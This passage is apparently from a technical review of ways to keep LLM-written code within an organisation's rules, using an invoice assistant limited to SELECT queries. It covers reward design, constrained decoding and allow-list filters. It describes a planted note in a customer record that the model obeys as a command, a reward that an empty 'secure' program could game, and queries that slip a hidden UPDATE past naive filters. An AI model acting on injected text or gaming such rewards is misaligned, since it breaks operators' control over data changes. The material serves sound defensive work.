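Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the conventional analyser with a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities. They considered analysers too slow for training, too limited in the weaknesses they cover, and often unable to handle code that does not compile on its own. Across four benchmarks, their detector found 81.2% of vulnerable programs on average, and 59.4% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. With these error rates, training will sometimes reward vulnerable code and often penalise harmless code.

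Wu and colleagues generated 24,000 programming tasks likely to produce vulnerable code, in five languages. Writing tests for so many tasks would have cost too much. Their method, SecCoderX, instead compares each new program with the one that the original model wrote for the same task. The reward has four components:

- *r*_fmt is 1 if the answer puts its code in the required format, and 0 otherwise.
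- *r*_vul is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability, and 0 otherwise.
- *r*_len is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.
- *r*_ast runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two programs are in structure, ignoring the names of variables.

The total is

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}}).$$

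An empty program contains no vulnerability. With only the format and vulnerability rewards, it would score 3, the same as a secure program that does the job. The length reward separates them, as three worked cases show:

| Program | *r*_fmt | *r*_vul | *r*_len | *r*_ast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, similar to the original | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Vulnerable, similar to the original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
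| Empty | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

The last term of the formula multiplies the security reward by the length reward, so an empty program loses more for being "secure" than it gains. However, the empty program also scores five points less than a vulnerable one. That ranking makes sense when every task has a secure solution, but it would be wrong when the invoice assistant is asked to mark an invoice as paid, which it has to decline. PurpCode's reward suits that case better because it scores a refusal higher than a violation.

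Wu and colleagues measured success with the effective safety rate, the average functionality score across all programs, with vulnerable programs scored as zero. On three models, SecCoderX raised this rate by about 2 to 3.5 percentage points, or roughly 10% of the starting values. The share of secure programs rose by 5 to 8 points. These gains are modest, and even the best of the three models still wrote vulnerable code for almost half of the security tasks.

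The experiments also support the length reward less strongly than the arithmetic does. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the share of secure programs fell by 5.73 points, but the functionality score rose slightly. The model evidently did not start producing empty programs, perhaps because other parts of the reward still discouraged them. Removing the structural comparison lowered the functionality score by 5.55 points but slightly raised the effective safety rate.

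### Testing security and function together

In *Position*, an AAAI symposium paper, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) reviewed five methods for generating secure code, including SVEN and SafeCoder. They argue that researchers have too often measured security and function on different tasks, which can hide a loss of function. Their main evidence is that SVEN scored much lower on secure-pass@1 than on the older security measure. Most of this drop comes from secure-pass@1 being stricter, though they describe it as a collapse. SVEN still scored slightly higher on secure-pass@1 than the model without SVEN's training.

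Tessa and colleagues showed that a security verdict can depend on which tool checks the code, though they did not run a joint test of their own. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, found nothing wrong with a program written by SVEN, but another analyser and a language model both flagged a serious vulnerability in it. Training with CodeQL as the only source of reward would have encouraged the model to write code like this.

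Joint tests by other researchers support their concern, at least for SafeCoder. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with each of three methods. The first three columns are averages over two security benchmarks, and the last gives results from a test of ordinary programming.

| Method | Secure programs | Function | Effective safety rate | Ordinary programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47.57% | 57.25% | 32.45% | 79.88% |
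| ProSec | 48.30% | 37.15% | 20.53% | 59.51% |
| SafeCoder | 43.71% | 40.35% | 20.15% | 62.07% |
| SecCoderX | 54.03% | 56.31% | 35.82% | 82.74% |

Another language model judged part of the function score, because one of the benchmarks has no tests. Liu and colleagues found a similar loss with SafeCoder on a larger model, whose score on the same ordinary programming test dropped from 79.9% to 48.8%. However, Wu and colleagues found that SafeCoder raised the ordinary programming score of the much weaker CodeLlama-7B from 25.98% to 34.88%. SafeCoder's training data includes general exercises, which may help a weak model but hold back a strong one.

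Wu and colleagues found that ProSec caused a large loss of function, whereas Liu and colleagues found a small gain, from 79.9% to 82.3%. They used models of different sizes, and Wu and colleagues had to reproduce the ProSec training for the model in the table. A training method's effect on function therefore seems to depend on the model and the training details, so results from one model are a poor guide to another.

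PurpCode's own results also show a much smaller gain when code must work as well as be secure. On CodeLMSec, a benchmark that scores only security, the share of secure programs rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. On the Python tasks of CWEval, which require both, the score rose from 48% to 52%. All the reported scores on those tasks are multiples of 4%, which suggests that there are about 25 tasks and that the gain came from just one of them.

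### Training on one organisation's rule

Most of this evidence concerns general security, where researchers can use existing analysers and public collections of vulnerable code. An UPDATE statement is ordinary, correct code, so general security training does not teach the model to avoid it.

*CertiCoder*, by Gou, Yao and colleagues, is a step towards training on a specific rulebook. It trains models to follow MISRA C:2012, a set of guidelines for using the programming language C where software faults can endanger people. A checking tool identifies which rule a program breaks, and the training contrasts programs that keep that rule with programs that break it. The models are first taught the rules, then given supervised fine-tuning, and finally given preference training organised by rule. Gou and colleagues report that the share of programs that both followed the guidelines and worked rose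 from almost zero to "measurable" levels, and that the models mostly kept their ability to write working code. But thousands of programmers already follow MISRA C, whereas a company's own rule may exist only in an internal document.

The closest evidence on a company's own rule comes from *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025). The study used two public sets of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles with different permissions. One role might have access to every table, while another might have access to the student table except for the email address column. The model had to write a query if the role permitted it and otherwise answer "Access Denied".

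Klisura and colleagues compared prompting, a second step in which a language model checks the query against the permissions, and fine-tuning on Spider. The table gives the F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. A perfect score is 1. The scores for prompting and checking are for prompts without worked examples.

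| Model and test data | Prompting | Separate check | Fine-tuning on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Spider | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA 3.1, Spider | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B, BIRD | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 3.1, BIRD | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning did best on Spider but lost most of its advantage on BIRD, whose databases the models had not trained on. There, the fine-tuned Mistral model answered about one in five forbidden requests, and 44% of its refusals were unjustified. The Spider score may also be too high, because the same database could appear in both the training and test data with different roles. Klisura and colleagues did keep the test questions and the combinations of database and role out of the training data.

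The permissions stayed in the prompt throughout, so the results do not show whether a trained model would follow a rule without being reminded of it. All the policies concerned who may read what, and none prohibited updates. No study discussed here has trained a model on one organisation's ban on changing data and then measured how often it broke the ban.

Keeping a rule against UPDATE statements in the prompt lets the same model also serve an application that needs to update invoices. A model trained never to write UPDATE would be useless there. The company could train a separate version for each application, but it would need access to the weights and would have to retrain whenever the rule changed.

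A company with a reliable checker for its rule could use that checker to reward the model during training. It could also run the checker on every finished program. Training would then mainly reduce how many programs the checker rejects.

### Why violations remain possible

The function that computes a language model's probabilities gives every token a value above zero, so training can make UPDATE very unlikely but not impossible. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token. This helps as long as that token is SELECT, but an unusual request may make it UPDATE.

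Reinforcement learning also becomes less effective as violations become rarer. PurpCode's algorithm learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. If every answer in the group keeps the rule and earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. If a model breaks the rule in 0.1% of its programs and the trainer draws eight answers per prompt, only about 0.8% of the groups will contain a violation to learn from. Trainers can search first for prompts that make violations more likely, as Liu and colleagues did.

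A low rate can still matter when a model writes many programs. If each program has a probability *p* of breaking the rule, and the programs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* programs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each program has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 programs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An accounts department that asks 50 questions a day would reach 1,000 programs in 20 working days. To keep the chance of a violation over 1,000 programs below 1%, the company would need a rate of about 0.001% per program. Staff repeat similar questions, so real requests are not fully independent, and violations may come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

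The security benchmarks show failure rates far higher than 0.1%, but they use prompts meant to provoke violations, so they do not give the rate for ordinary requests. To be 95% confident that this rate is below 0.1%, the company would have to test about 3,000 independent programs and find no violations. For a limit of 0.001%, it would have to test about 300,000.

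## Blocking forbidden tokens during generation

Constrained decoding can reduce the probability of an UPDATE statement to zero, whereas prompting and training can only make one less likely. Before each draw, the constrainer removes every token that would make the program break the rule. If the constrainer is sound, no finished program breaks the rule its designers encoded.

This guarantee does not depend on the model's behaviour. Suppose a customer has typed "mark all my invoices as paid" into a notes field, and the model treats the note as a command. The probability of UPDATE might rise from 0.02 to 0.98 and that of SELECT fall to 0.01. The prompt instruction and any training have failed, but the constrainer still sets the probability of UPDATE to zero. If SELECT is the only permitted token, its probability becomes one.

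With a sound constrainer, the company also doesn't need to estimate a violation rate, because the chance of a violation is zero however many programs the model writes.

### The algorithm

The software repeats five steps for every token:

1. The model reads the prompt and the prefix and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities.
2. The constrainer adds each candidate token *t* to the prefix and tests whether at least one program that follows the rule begins with the result.
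3. The constrainer records the answer in a mask, *m*(*t*), which is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one. The end marker gets a 1 only if the program is already complete and follows the rule.
4. The software multiplies each probability by its mask value and rescales the results so that they add up to one.
5. The software draws a token from the new probabilities and adds it to the prefix.

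In the notation used earlier, with *x* for the prompt, the fourth step is

$$P_C(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}) = \frac{P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})\, m(y_n)}{\sum_t P(t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})\, m(t)}.$$

The guarantee follows from the second and third steps. Every token that passes leaves at least one permitted way to finish the program, and the end marker passes only when the program has reached a permitted ending. If the budget runs out first, the program is incomplete and the software must discard it instead of running it. If the mask is zero for every token, the denominator is zero and generation cannot continue.

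### A grammar that allows only SELECT

A grammar is a set of rules that spells out which strings a language contains. This tiny one covers a single kind of query on the invoice table, and the vertical bar means "or":

```
query   → "SELECT " columns " FROM invoices WHERE status = " value ";"
columns → column | column ", " columns
column  → "customer" | "due_date"
value   → "'unpaid'" | "'overdue'"
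```

One query it allows is `SELECT customer, due_date FROM invoices WHERE status = 'unpaid';`. No string in this language contains UPDATE. A second statement is also impossible, because only the end marker can follow the semicolon.

The table shows three steps in the generation of such a query. The probabilities are invented, and the constrainer rejects all tokens not listed.

| Prefix | Candidate token | Model's probability | Allowed | After rescaling |
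|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `SELECT` | 0.970 | yes | 0.999 |
| (empty) | `SEL` | 0.001 | yes | 0.001 |
| (empty) | `UPDATE` | 0.020 | no | 0 |
| (empty) | `WITH` | 0.006 | no | 0 |
| `SELECT` | space + `customer` | 0.50 | yes | 0.77 |
| `SELECT` | space + `due` | 0.15 | yes | 0.23 |
| `SELECT` | space + `*` | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| ... `status = 'unpaid` | `';` | 0.70 | yes | 0.78 |
| ... `status = 'unpaid` | `'` | 0.20 | yes | 0.22 |
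| ... `status = 'unpaid` | `')` | 0.06 | no | 0 |

At the first step, the constrainer allows `SEL` because the next token could be `ECT`. It rejects `WITH` because this grammar has no rule for it, although many harmless queries begin with that word. At the second step, it rejects the asterisk, SQL's shorthand for "all columns". The grammar is sound for the rule against updates but very far from complete.

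A model's tokens are character sequences that occur often in its training text, and they may not line up with the elements of a grammar. In the third step, the token `';` contains both the quotation mark that closes the value and the semicolon that ends the query. The constrainer therefore has to check each token against the grammar character by character. It accepts `';` because both characters fit, and rejects `')` because the second does not. Checking only the first character would let `')` through, and requiring every token to be a whole grammar element would block `';`, the model's most likely choice here.

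This grammar also leaves the model no way to decline. If someone in accounts asks it to mark an invoice as paid, the mask forces it to write a SELECT query, and the user may believe the invoice was updated. The designer can add an alternative to the first rule, such as the fixed text `CANNOT ANSWER`, but the model still has to generate it instead of a query. In June 2026, researchers reported that grammar constraints can weaken a model's refusals.

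A useful grammar would need joins, dates, totals and probably function calls. The designer has to recheck that the grammar is sound after each addition, because even a SELECT query can change data if it calls a function.

### What a rule needs

Maninger, Narasimhan and Mezini (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI Software Development Assistance*, proposed a coding assistant whose users could pick a set of constraints to suit their programming language and field. They saw constrained decoding as a way to set a lower bound on code quality, since even the best model will sometimes write bad code. They added that the constrainer must be able to check a rule from the prefix alone, and for efficiency should do so incrementally, without reanalysing the whole program at each step.

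The rule "start with SELECT" easily meets the first condition, but "check the user's input before using it" is harder. Fu and colleagues point out that a prefix without the check may still be followed by one, so its absence does not show that the finished program will break the rule. The constrainer can wait and block the first token that would use the unchecked input. It can also withhold the end marker until the required code is present. For a rule such as "finish within two seconds", however, it often cannot tell whether the code complies until the program runs.

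The second condition is that the constrainer must be fast enough to run at every step. In a program of 500 tokens, a constrainer that rereads the whole prefix at each step reads 125,250 tokens instead of 500. It also has to test many candidate tokens at each step. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a test that takes one millisecond, computing a full mask would take 32 seconds per generated token. The tiny SELECT grammar avoids this because its constrainer only needs to store its current position in the grammar.

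Designers take shortcuts when tests are slower. *TreeCoder*, a framework by Princis, Sharma and David (2026), tests only a sample of candidate tokens, such as the five most probable. Forbidden tokens are still blocked, but the constrainer may miss a permitted token outside the sample. TreeCoder can also sample at random according to the model's probabilities, but in the planted-note example this could miss SELECT, which had a probability of only 0.01. Developers can therefore list tokens that the framework must always test.

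Another shortcut is to test only the continuation the search has selected. Princis and colleagues did this for Rust, where their analyser takes about a second per check. If the analyser finds an error, the search returns to the start of the last line and tries a different continuation. This raised the share of programs that compiled from 63.8% to 88.3%, and the mean time per task from 4.7 to 21.4 seconds.

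Maninger and colleagues also warned that a complex rule may make the constrainer unsound, incomplete or both, and that an overly strict one can leave the model able only to stop or write valid but useless code. To measure how much a constraint matters, they suggested running the model without it and counting how many outputs the constrainer would have changed. The company could do this with its query logs before deploying a constrainer.

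### From form to meaning: AGDecode

A grammar can exclude a word from generated code, but it can't be used to predict what value a variable will hold when the code runs. If the invoice assistant wrote Python instead of SQL, its code might build a query from several variables, and their values would determine whether the program updates the database.

Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, extended constrained decoding to rules of this kind. They worked with the language C, and their opening example is an unfinished program:

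```
void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
```

The function malloc requests memory and returns its address, or NULL if the request fails. The program then writes to that address, stored in x, without checking it. It also divides by num, which may be zero. Both statements are grammatical, but either can cause undefined behavior under the C standard, which no later code can repair. A sound constrainer would therefore have to allow the write only after a test that x is not NULL, and the division only after a test that num is not zero.

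AGDecode represents the prefix as a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together. The tree has a hole wherever the model has yet to write something. Each node carries facts, such as which variables exist and what the code so far has established about their values. The designer writes a condition on these facts for every construct in the language. The condition for division, for instance, requires a nonzero divisor.

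The framework translates the tree, its holes and the conditions into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy such formulas or a proof that none exists. For each candidate token, the solver has to decide whether

$$\exists\,\text{completion}\;\; \forall\,\text{runs}:\ \text{no condition fails},$$

which means that the model could still fill the holes so that the program is safe in every run.

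Maghera and colleagues explain the holes with a small invented language. Suppose the prefix is `str foo =`, which declares a string variable called `foo`. The hole after the equals sign could be filled by a string literal, an integer, a decimal number, an existing variable or a sum. Numbers have the wrong type, no other variable exists yet, and a sum in this language is never a string, so only a string literal fits. If the model writes `"bar"`, the constrainer accepts it, but it would reject a plus sign after that because the expression would then have to be a sum.

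*ChopChop* also lets designers program rules about meaning, but they must write the procedure that removes bad programs from the set of possible completions. In AGDecode they write only the conditions, and an existing solver does the search. Maghera and colleagues argue that AGDecode's approach suits rules about values much better, though they did not test the two systems against each other.

AGDecode is provably sound and complete with an ideal solver, one that always reaches an answer, and the core of the proof has been checked by computer. Real solvers sometimes stop without an answer or run out of time. When that happens, AGDecode's conservative mode rejects the token, which preserves soundness but may block good code. Its speculative mode accepts the token and continues generating, but the prefix isn't known to be safe until a later check of the longer prefix succeeds.

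The experiment used speculative mode. Maghera and colleagues gave 77 programming tasks that involve memory, adapted from a C++ benchmark, to CodeLlama-13B. They enforced rules against using NULL addresses, dividing by zero and reading variables before they are set. The solver had five seconds per check. The table covers three temperature settings.

| Result of the check | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.7 | Median time |
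|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token rejected | 46.1% | 43.9% | 38.9% | 0.001 to 0.002 s |
| Token proved acceptable | 30.6% | 30.8% | 39.4% | 1.1 to 2.0 s |
| No answer in time | 23.3% | 25.4% | 21.7% | 5 s |

Speculative mode accepts the tokens in the last two rows, so 35% to 45% of the accepted tokens went through before the solver reached a verdict. At the lowest temperature, the 912 checks without an answer also took 4,560 seconds, more than two seconds for each accepted token. In their abstract, Maghera and colleagues describe the overhead as modest at regular program boundaries, such as the end of a statement, but in their discussion of limitations they call checks on single tokens mostly infeasible.

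Checking unfinished statements caused more delay than the length of the program did. When the model had written only `i` inside an array's brackets, the solver had to consider every expression that begins with that letter. Once the statement was complete, the check was simple. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement and going back if the check fails. Their prototype could not go back, so it could not recover from dead ends. After writing the asterisk in `*arr`, the model had to use an address, and if the code so far had not tested one, generation almost always failed.

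The evidence for the method is mainly examples. In one, the solver verified a program that began by asserting that an array's address was valid. When Maghera and colleagues removed that line, the constrainer blocked the bracket needed to read from the array. They did not report how many of the finished programs obeyed the rules, how many performed the requested task, or how often the model broke the rules without AGDecode. The prompt also asked for memory-safe code, so some programs might have been safe without AGDecode. The system has no full model of memory, and designers must write its conditions by hand, which Maghera and colleagues consider highly prone to error.

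### Constraints against security training

Fu and colleagues ran an early comparison of constrained decoding and training in 2024. Their benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python that tend to lead to insecure code, covering 34 types of weakness. Each prompt comes with tests of whether the program works.

For every prompt, the researchers wrote constraints, each a keyword or short template that the program had to include or avoid. A C program that formats text, for example, had to use snprintf, which limits how much it writes, instead of sprintf, which does not. A program that reads from an array had to check that the index was within the array. Fu and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation for writing such constraints.

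Because masking only excludes phrases, Fu and colleagues needed another way to include required ones. They kept several partial programs at once and extended them at each step, both by drawing tokens that avoid the forbidden phrases and by inserting tokens from the required ones. They then grouped the candidates by progress towards the required phrases and kept the most probable in each group, so that they did not discard programs with an inserted phrase merely for being improbable.

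With these constraints, CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a secure-pass@1 of 51.25%, compared with 36.3% when it used SVEN's prefix tuning without constraints. (The 29.14% given earlier for SVEN came from a different sampling method.) Constraints improved all six open models tested, ranging from 2.7 to 34 billion parameters, and each then scored higher than GPT-4 without constraints.

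The comparison favoured the constraints because the people who wrote them knew which weakness each prompt was likely to provoke and which function would avoid it. SVEN was not given this information, and in ordinary use nobody has it in advance for every request. The keywords are also weak evidence that code is secure, since a program can call snprintf and still give it the wrong limit. CodeGuard+ therefore shows that specific knowledge, imposed during generation, can do more than general security training, but it does not test the guarantee that a sound constrainer would give.

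In *CoSec*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a much smaller model on secure code and ran it alongside the main one. At each step, the small model's probabilities shift the main model's towards secure tokens without forbidding any. In the invoice example, a small model trained on read-only queries might lower the probability of UPDATE from 0.02 to 0.002. Across six models, the average security ratio improved by between 5.02% and 37.14%, and Li and colleagues report that the code still worked as well as before. The method suits rules that nobody can write as an exact test, such as "prefer the safer library". For a rule against changing records, it has the same weakness as training, because an unusual request can still outweigh the shift.

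### Constraints against instructions in the prompt

Princis and colleagues more directly compared stating a rule in the prompt with enforcing it during generation. They gave CodeLlama-7B short Python tasks with several requirements in the prompt and counted how often the model broke each one. They then enforced the requirements one at a time during generation. Accuracy is the share of tasks whose program passed all tests.

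| Requirement | Broken when only in the prompt | Accuracy when enforced | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None enforced | – | 32.3% | 2.3 s |
| No comments | 4.1% | 32.8% | 2.2 s |
| Valid syntax | 2.4% | 34.0% | 2.4 s |
| Correct function name and number of arguments | 1.9% | 36.1% | 3.6 s |
| Correct types and syntax | 25.9% | 47.5% | 27.1 s |
| Runs without errors | 39.6% | 47.1% | 5.1 s |
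| Passes the tests in the prompt | 55.6% | 60.0% | 3.9 s |

The last row shows the largest gains, but its requirement that programs pass tests is unlike a safety rule. A program has to be complete before it can pass a test, so this constraint is a check on finished programs within a search that keeps several candidates. The tests it uses are also among those used to measure accuracy. Small differences in the table are not very reliable. Enforcing the correct function name and arguments raised accuracy by 3.8 points, even though the model got them wrong in only 1.9% of cases.

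"No comments" is the closest match to "no updates", because it bans something that a program can recognise in the text. CodeLlama-7B broke the rule in 4.1% of cases when the rule appeared only in the prompt. At that rate, an accounts department that asks 50 questions a day would get about two violations a day. Enforcing the ban did not reduce accuracy or add time. CodeLlama-7B is old and small, and a current model would probably break such a simple rule less often.

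Enforcement made a greater difference for models that ignored instructions. Mistral-7B kept adding explanations to its code although the prompt asked for code alone, and almost none of its answers could run. Princis and colleagues required every answer to start with `def`, Python's keyword for defining a function, and to contain no capital letters after the first line. Accuracy rose from near zero to 33.7%. The rule is crude, since it also excludes any program that uses True, False or None after the first line. DeepSeek-R1-7B writes out its reasoning first, so they applied the constraints only after the reasoning ended, and accuracy rose from near zero to 54.6%.

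They also tested the kind of loop that LangChain uses, in which software checks a finished program and has the model generate another if the program fails. All three methods in the next table required programs to have valid syntax, contain no comments and pass the tests in the prompt, with up to five attempts or five parallel candidates.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model its failed attempt and ask again | 47.5% | 11.0 s |
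| Generate afresh until a program passes | 57.6% | 5.7 s |
| Apply the constraints during generation | 60.7% | 3.2 s |

Showing the model its failed attempt did worst because the model often made small edits to a bad program instead of starting again. Constrained generation beat fresh attempts by only about three points. It was also faster, partly because it dropped bad candidates early and partly because it ran five candidates in parallel while the other methods ran theirs one after another.

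In these experiments, TreeCoder gave priority to programs that met the constraints but could return one that did not if the search found nothing better. That makes sense when the aim is a high score on programming tasks. To enforce a safety rule, the company would have to configure TreeCoder to return no program when the search finds none that meets the constraints.

### Constraints on calls to other systems

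Many company systems accept requests over the web, and the code a model writes for them mostly calls a particular address with particular arguments. Providers of web services usually publish a machine-readable specification that lists every endpoint (an address together with an operation such as reading or deleting) and the arguments it takes. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that converts any such specification into text patterns, which a constrainer uses to block anything the specification does not contain.

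The patterns narrow the choice in stages. Once the model has written the operation, it can choose only addresses that support it. After the address, it can write only that endpoint's arguments, and the constrainer does not let it close the list until it has included the required ones. The patterns must also handle small details correctly, such as not treating an escaped quotation mark inside a string as the end of the string. In Maninger and colleagues' experiments, models did produce code that got past the patterns because of such errors. The researchers wrote 125 test cases to confirm that the patterns allow and block the right code.

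The study compared constraints with retrieval, a form of prompting in which software searches the specification for the endpoints most relevant to the task and adds their descriptions to the prompt. The main test covered 24 open models and 395 tasks for four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. In one version the model wrote the whole API call, and in the other it received the correct endpoint and added only the arguments.

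Without retrieval or constraints, an average of 13% of calls were entirely correct, and 31% used an endpoint that does not exist. Retrieval raised the share of correct calls to 22% and removed about four-fifths of the invented endpoints. Constraints raised it to 28% and removed all of them. The benefit of constraints is larger than these averages suggest, because the averages without constraints leave out several models that produced no runnable code. With constraints, those models produced working calls and were included. When the model already had the endpoint, constraints raised correctness from 26% to 57%. Retrieval made almost no difference in that case, and it often led models to include every argument they had just read about, whether or not the task needed it.

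Combining retrieval with constraints gave the highest scores. With both, DeepSeek-Coder with 33 billion parameters reached 67% on whole calls, compared with 58% for the much stronger GPT-4o with neither. But on average, adding retrieval to constraints improved scores only on whole calls and lowered them somewhat when the endpoint was given.

Maninger and colleagues recommend constraints "unconditionally" for this kind of task, but their smaller test, with 28 tasks from real projects, gives some reason for caution. Constraints raised average correctness on whole calls by 69% relative to the unaided models, but lowered it for 6 of the 23 models. In the main test, the share of whole calls that ran dropped from 92% to 81%, possibly because masking distorts the model's choices. Generation was also 67% to 76% slower. Much of that delay arose because Maninger and colleagues had not optimised their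 prototype for speed, and they cite other systems that compute masks in advance and add almost no delay.

The method would suit a company whose invoicing system has a web interface. The developers could copy the interface's specification, delete every endpoint that changes data, and generate the patterns from what is left. The model would then be unable to write a call to a deleted endpoint. If the interface changed, the developers could regenerate the patterns instead of retraining the model. However, the constraints apply only while the model is writing a call. They don't control the value of a variable used as an argument, and code elsewhere in the program could reach the system by another route.

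### Which models accept a constraint

Maninger and colleagues could not apply their constraints to GPT-4o, because a full mask requires the ability to read and change the score of every possible next token before one is selected. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can do this. Widely used programs for running such models, including vLLM and llama.cpp, accept a grammar from the user and apply the mask.

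Users of a commercial model depend on the output constraints its provider offers. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs, which forces an answer to match a JSON schema (a description of the required fields and their types). With GPT-5, in August 2025, it also began letting developers use their own grammar to constrain the text a model sends to a tool. Google's Gemini service accepts schemas, and Anthropic added support for them in some Claude models in November 2025. Supported features differ between models, and providers often accept only part of the schema standard.

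A grammar can express the SELECT-only rule directly. A schema with a single text field called "query" does not enforce the rule, because the model can put an UPDATE statement in that field and still match the schema. The developers can instead define one field for the columns and another for the invoice status, each with a fixed list of permitted values. The company's software then builds the SELECT statement from these values, so the model writes no SQL.

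## Checking finished code and restricting what it can do

A company that uses a commercial model usually cannot retrain it or mask its tokens. But the company can inspect the finished code and restrict the database account, network and computer that the code uses. These protections stay in place when the company switches to another model.

A finished program is also easier to judge than a prefix because the checker can examine all of the code. If the checker is a fixed program, it always gives the same verdict on the same code. The company can store each query with its verdict so that an auditor can repeat the check a year later.

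A permission enforced by the database does not depend on the model, so it holds even if a note planted in a customer's record has made the model almost certain to write an UPDATE. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that answers questions over a read-only connection to a PostgreSQL database, and calls this "strictly more reliable than prompt-based guardrails alone".

### Filters that match words

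The simplest filter searches the text of a query for forbidden words before the query runs. It takes almost no time, but a search for "update" would reject this harmless query:

```
SELECT customer, last_update FROM invoices WHERE status = 'unpaid';
```

The column's name contains the forbidden word. The developer can tell the filter to match only whole words, which lets `last_update` through. But the filter would still reject a search for invoices whose notes mention a change of address:

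```
SELECT customer FROM invoices WHERE note LIKE '%update address%';
```

Here "update" is part of the text to look for, not a command.

The same filter also misses real violations. DELETE and MERGE can change data without the word UPDATE, so the developer has to list every such command. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT * INTO old_invoices FROM invoices` creates a new table, even though it starts with SELECT like an ordinary query. If the model writes Python, the program can join "UP" and "DATE" while it runs, so the forbidden word never appears in the code.

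### Filters that match structure

A better filter first parses the query into a syntax tree. In the tree, `last_update` is a column name and `'%update address%'` is a text value, so the filter can't mistake either for a command. The filter can then require a single statement that only reads data.

The filter has to examine the whole tree, because PostgreSQL lets a query contain an update:

```
WITH late AS (
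  UPDATE invoices SET status = 'overdue'
  WHERE due_date < CURRENT_DATE RETURNING customer
)
SELECT customer FROM late;
```

This is one statement, and PostgreSQL's parser classifies it as a SELECT. It returns the customers with late invoices, but it also changes their records. A filter that checks only the type of the outermost statement would accept it.

Developers can give a filter a list of forbidden constructs or a list of permitted ones, called an allow-list. An allow-list is safer because the filter rejects any construct that its designer did not think of. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent whose allow-list excludes all commands that change data or tables. The agent's checks also reject queries that use unknown tables or retired columns. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, though the actual false-alarm rate could still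 be as high as about 2%.

*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a system for analysing crash data whose validator accepts only a single read-only statement. The system repeats this check immediately before it contacts the database, in case anything has altered the query since the first check.

Neither validator can confirm that a query answers the question. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, 14 of 86 answers that passed the checks during development were wrong. A query that returns the wrong list of overdue customers doesn't change the records, but the accounts staff may act on the list.

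The tree also does not show what a database function such as `close_old_invoices()` does, because the function's code is stored in the database. The designer can restrict queries to functions that somebody has inspected. The filter's parser must also interpret the query exactly as the database does. MySQL, for example, executes the text inside comments that begin with `/*!`, but a parser written for another database would skip it.

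### STELP: an allow-list that also controls execution

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) applied the allow-list approach to Python. The system parses a program and compares its syntax tree with a list of permitted language features, functions and packages. It then runs the program one statement at a time through its own code, which limits running time, loop depth and calls to outside tools. The company can set these limits for each application.

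The safety test started with 164 short programs from HumanEval, a common set of programming exercises. A language model inserted faults such as endless loops or the execution of untrusted code, and people removed unsuitable results, leaving 470 unsafe programs covering 12 kinds of fault. STELP blocked all of them and ran 98.1% of the safe programs, wrongly blocking about three. CodeShield, Meta's pattern-based analyser, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

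This test was easier than most real uses would be. Shinde and colleagues wrote the list of permissions by hand to include only what the safe programs needed. STELP stopped 311 of the 470 unsafe programs because they used a function that was not on the list. Another 30 ended in errors such as a wrong data type or a division by zero, which would normally stop a Python program anyway. A company would have to write its list before it knew what programs the model would produce, so it should expect more false alarms. The comparison with CodeShield is also uneven. According to the researchers, CodeShield supports only two of the 12 kinds of fault in the test, and the test left out three others that CodeShield does support, including SQL injection.

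STELP usually added little delay. Across 262 programs, it took a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93 milliseconds longer than Python alone, with a worst case of 520 milliseconds. It produced the expected output on all 361 programs compatible with the test configuration.

STELP enforces some rules only when execution reaches the forbidden line. In one example from the paper, a program calls two permitted tools, one of which adds a record to a database, and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the connection, but the earlier calls have already run.

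STELP supports only Python so far. If the company let the invoice assistant's Python code call a `run_query` function, it would still need a separate check on the SQL text passed to that function.

### Static analysis that follows data

In a Python program, the line that contacts the database may include only the name of a variable:

```
action = "UPDATE invoices SET status = 'overdue'"
if mark_late:
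    query = action + " WHERE due_date < CURRENT_DATE"
else:
    query = "SELECT customer FROM invoices"
db.execute(query)
```

A data-flow analyser traces the text from `action` into `query` and then into `db.execute`. Before the program runs, it can report that an UPDATE may reach the database.

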